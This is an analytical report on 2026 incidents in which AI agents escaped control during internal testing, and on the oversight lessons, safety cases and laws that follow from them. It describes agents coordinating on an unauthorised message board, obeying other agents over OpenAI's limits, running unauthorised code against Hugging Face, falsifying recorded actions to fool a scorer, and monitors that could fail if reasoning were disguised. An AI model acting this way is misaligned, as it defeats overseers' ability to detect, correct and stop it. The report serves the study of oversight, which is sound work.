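In the two incidents with the most detailed public accounts, intervention was the part of the control loop that worked best. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing and an hour to stop them. At OpenAI, someone noticed part of the problem in May, but the information didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests in July.

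*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes about 30 general ways in which control can fail, and two of them resemble these cases. In one, a controller sees accurately what a system is doing but is wrong about what counts as a threat. OpenAI's responders removed exposed credentials and repaired a service but didn't realise that supposedly isolated agents were working together. In the other, a controller trusts a system too much because of past performance. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

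Agents can also interfere with sensing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. These were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents didn't appear to try to alter their written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors depend on that reasoning, so they would become much less useful if agents learned to disguise it.

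Some agents obeyed one another even as they ignored OpenAI's limits. They developed commands such as HOLD and STOP to coordinate their work, though they didn't always follow them. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this might do real harm, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that readily obeys orders is safe only if it can tell who has the authority to give them, which is why Li and colleagues include a clear hierarchy of control signals in their design.

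Limits on how long agents run may have helped weaken the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell. But a time limit on each agent doesn't limit a project that other agents can continue through shared notes. The agent that started the message board gave its findings to another with the same task and a larger budget, and some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the group.

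The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, argues in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that developers can only patch bad behaviour by trial and error, because they grow models through automated training instead of designing them. For example, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok began making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". This is good evidence that developers can't reliably predict the effects of their changes, but weaker evidence that they can't intervene afterwards, since xAI could still change Grok's instructions.

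### Stopping agents that resist

Most of these agents were mainly trying to complete a task rather than evade human control, so the ease of stopping them is weak evidence about how hard it would be to stop agents that try to resist.

METR had looked at this question a few months earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring. In the playbook's terms, such an event would have low persistence.

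METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. It tentatively plans a similar study in late 2026, which could measure it again. The evidence is less independent than it should be, because any company could withdraw silently and remove non-public information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

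The incidents don't settle whether people can keep control in the long run. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI's repair in July kept agents off the message board for less than a day, and its new safeguards in August didn't prevent the lapse in September. One reason for hope is that investigators found specific causes for the attack, and the September lapse, as reported, was far smaller. But this evidence covers only a few months and one kind of system, and lasting control depends on how the chance of serious failure changes from one generation of models to the next.

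Companies could help measure controllability by publishing how long they took to notice each incident and then to contain it. Faster detection isn't necessarily an improvement if the agents also get faster. Suppose that with each new generation of agents, people notice problems in half the time, but the agents work three times as fast. The amount agents get done before anyone notices would then grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, and by a factor of about 58 over ten generations.

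OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a large improvement on eight days, but agents on the July message board exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic, which would save time but make people depend on the software that decides which cases are severe.

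One of the independent investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The worry is reasonable, because agents that were better at hiding might not leave such an obvious trail. But fewer visible incidents could also mean that the safeguards had improved, and we can't tell which is true from the number of incidents alone.

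### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from safety-critical industries and reconsiders how it should apply to the most advanced AI systems.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. Suppose a developer claims that agents in a test are very unlikely to reach the internet without someone noticing. The case might show that the agents escape their isolation in 1 in 100 runs and that a monitor misses 1 in 20 escapes. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 in 2,000 runs.

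The calculation also makes its assumptions visible. If the monitor isn't running, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in 100, which is 20 times as high. Anyone writing such a case for OpenAI's July tests would have had to explain why the monitors were off and decide whether the isolation had been repaired. The question about the repair might have led them to the team that saw the first message board in May.

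Developers usually write safety cases for systems they want to release. A case written at that stage would have been too late to prevent the July attack, which happened during internal testing. Requiring a case before a training run or a dangerous test can start or continue would cover this earlier stage. In August OpenAI was already keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about alignment and tested its safeguards. In September it argued that the United States should have mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

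A safety case for a training run is harder to make than one for a finished product, because the model changes throughout the run. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one run that contributed to the model behind the attack. A safety case that was sound at the start of that run could have been false by the end. The developer would therefore have to review the case at fixed points and specify in advance which results would stop the run. For instance, it might stop training if agents sent unauthorised messages in more than one task in 10,000.

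Safety cases are also limited by the evidence available. A case based on tests has the same limits as those tests, including the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested. A company that has spent heavily on a training run has a strong reason to accept its own case for continuing, so someone outside the company should have the power to reject it.

### What laws ask about loss of control

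Stix and colleagues describe how three legal texts deal with loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

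These texts define loss of control differently. The definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. The July attack clearly meets that definition, but so might a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The International AI Safety Report, an influential expert survey, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the July attack.

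Regulators could use the playbook's grades to match duties to the seriousness of an event, as Apollo Research recommends. But they should not wait for serious harm before requiring a report. Although the July attack caused limited known damage, it revealed a great deal about how isolation, monitoring and communication within a company can fail. When writing reporting rules, regulators should therefore also consider how far agents got beyond their limits and how long it took anyone to notice.

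They also need to cover models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company intends to meet its duties in California and the EU, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use in only some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. Several of this year's incidents happened during testing, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them.

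A developer can meet duties to assess, reduce and report risks without showing that people will keep control of its systems for as long as those systems exist. This is a reasonable compromise for today's agents, since people can still shut them down and rebuild what they damaged. The same compromise would be much harder to justify for machinery that could maintain itself, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct or report it.
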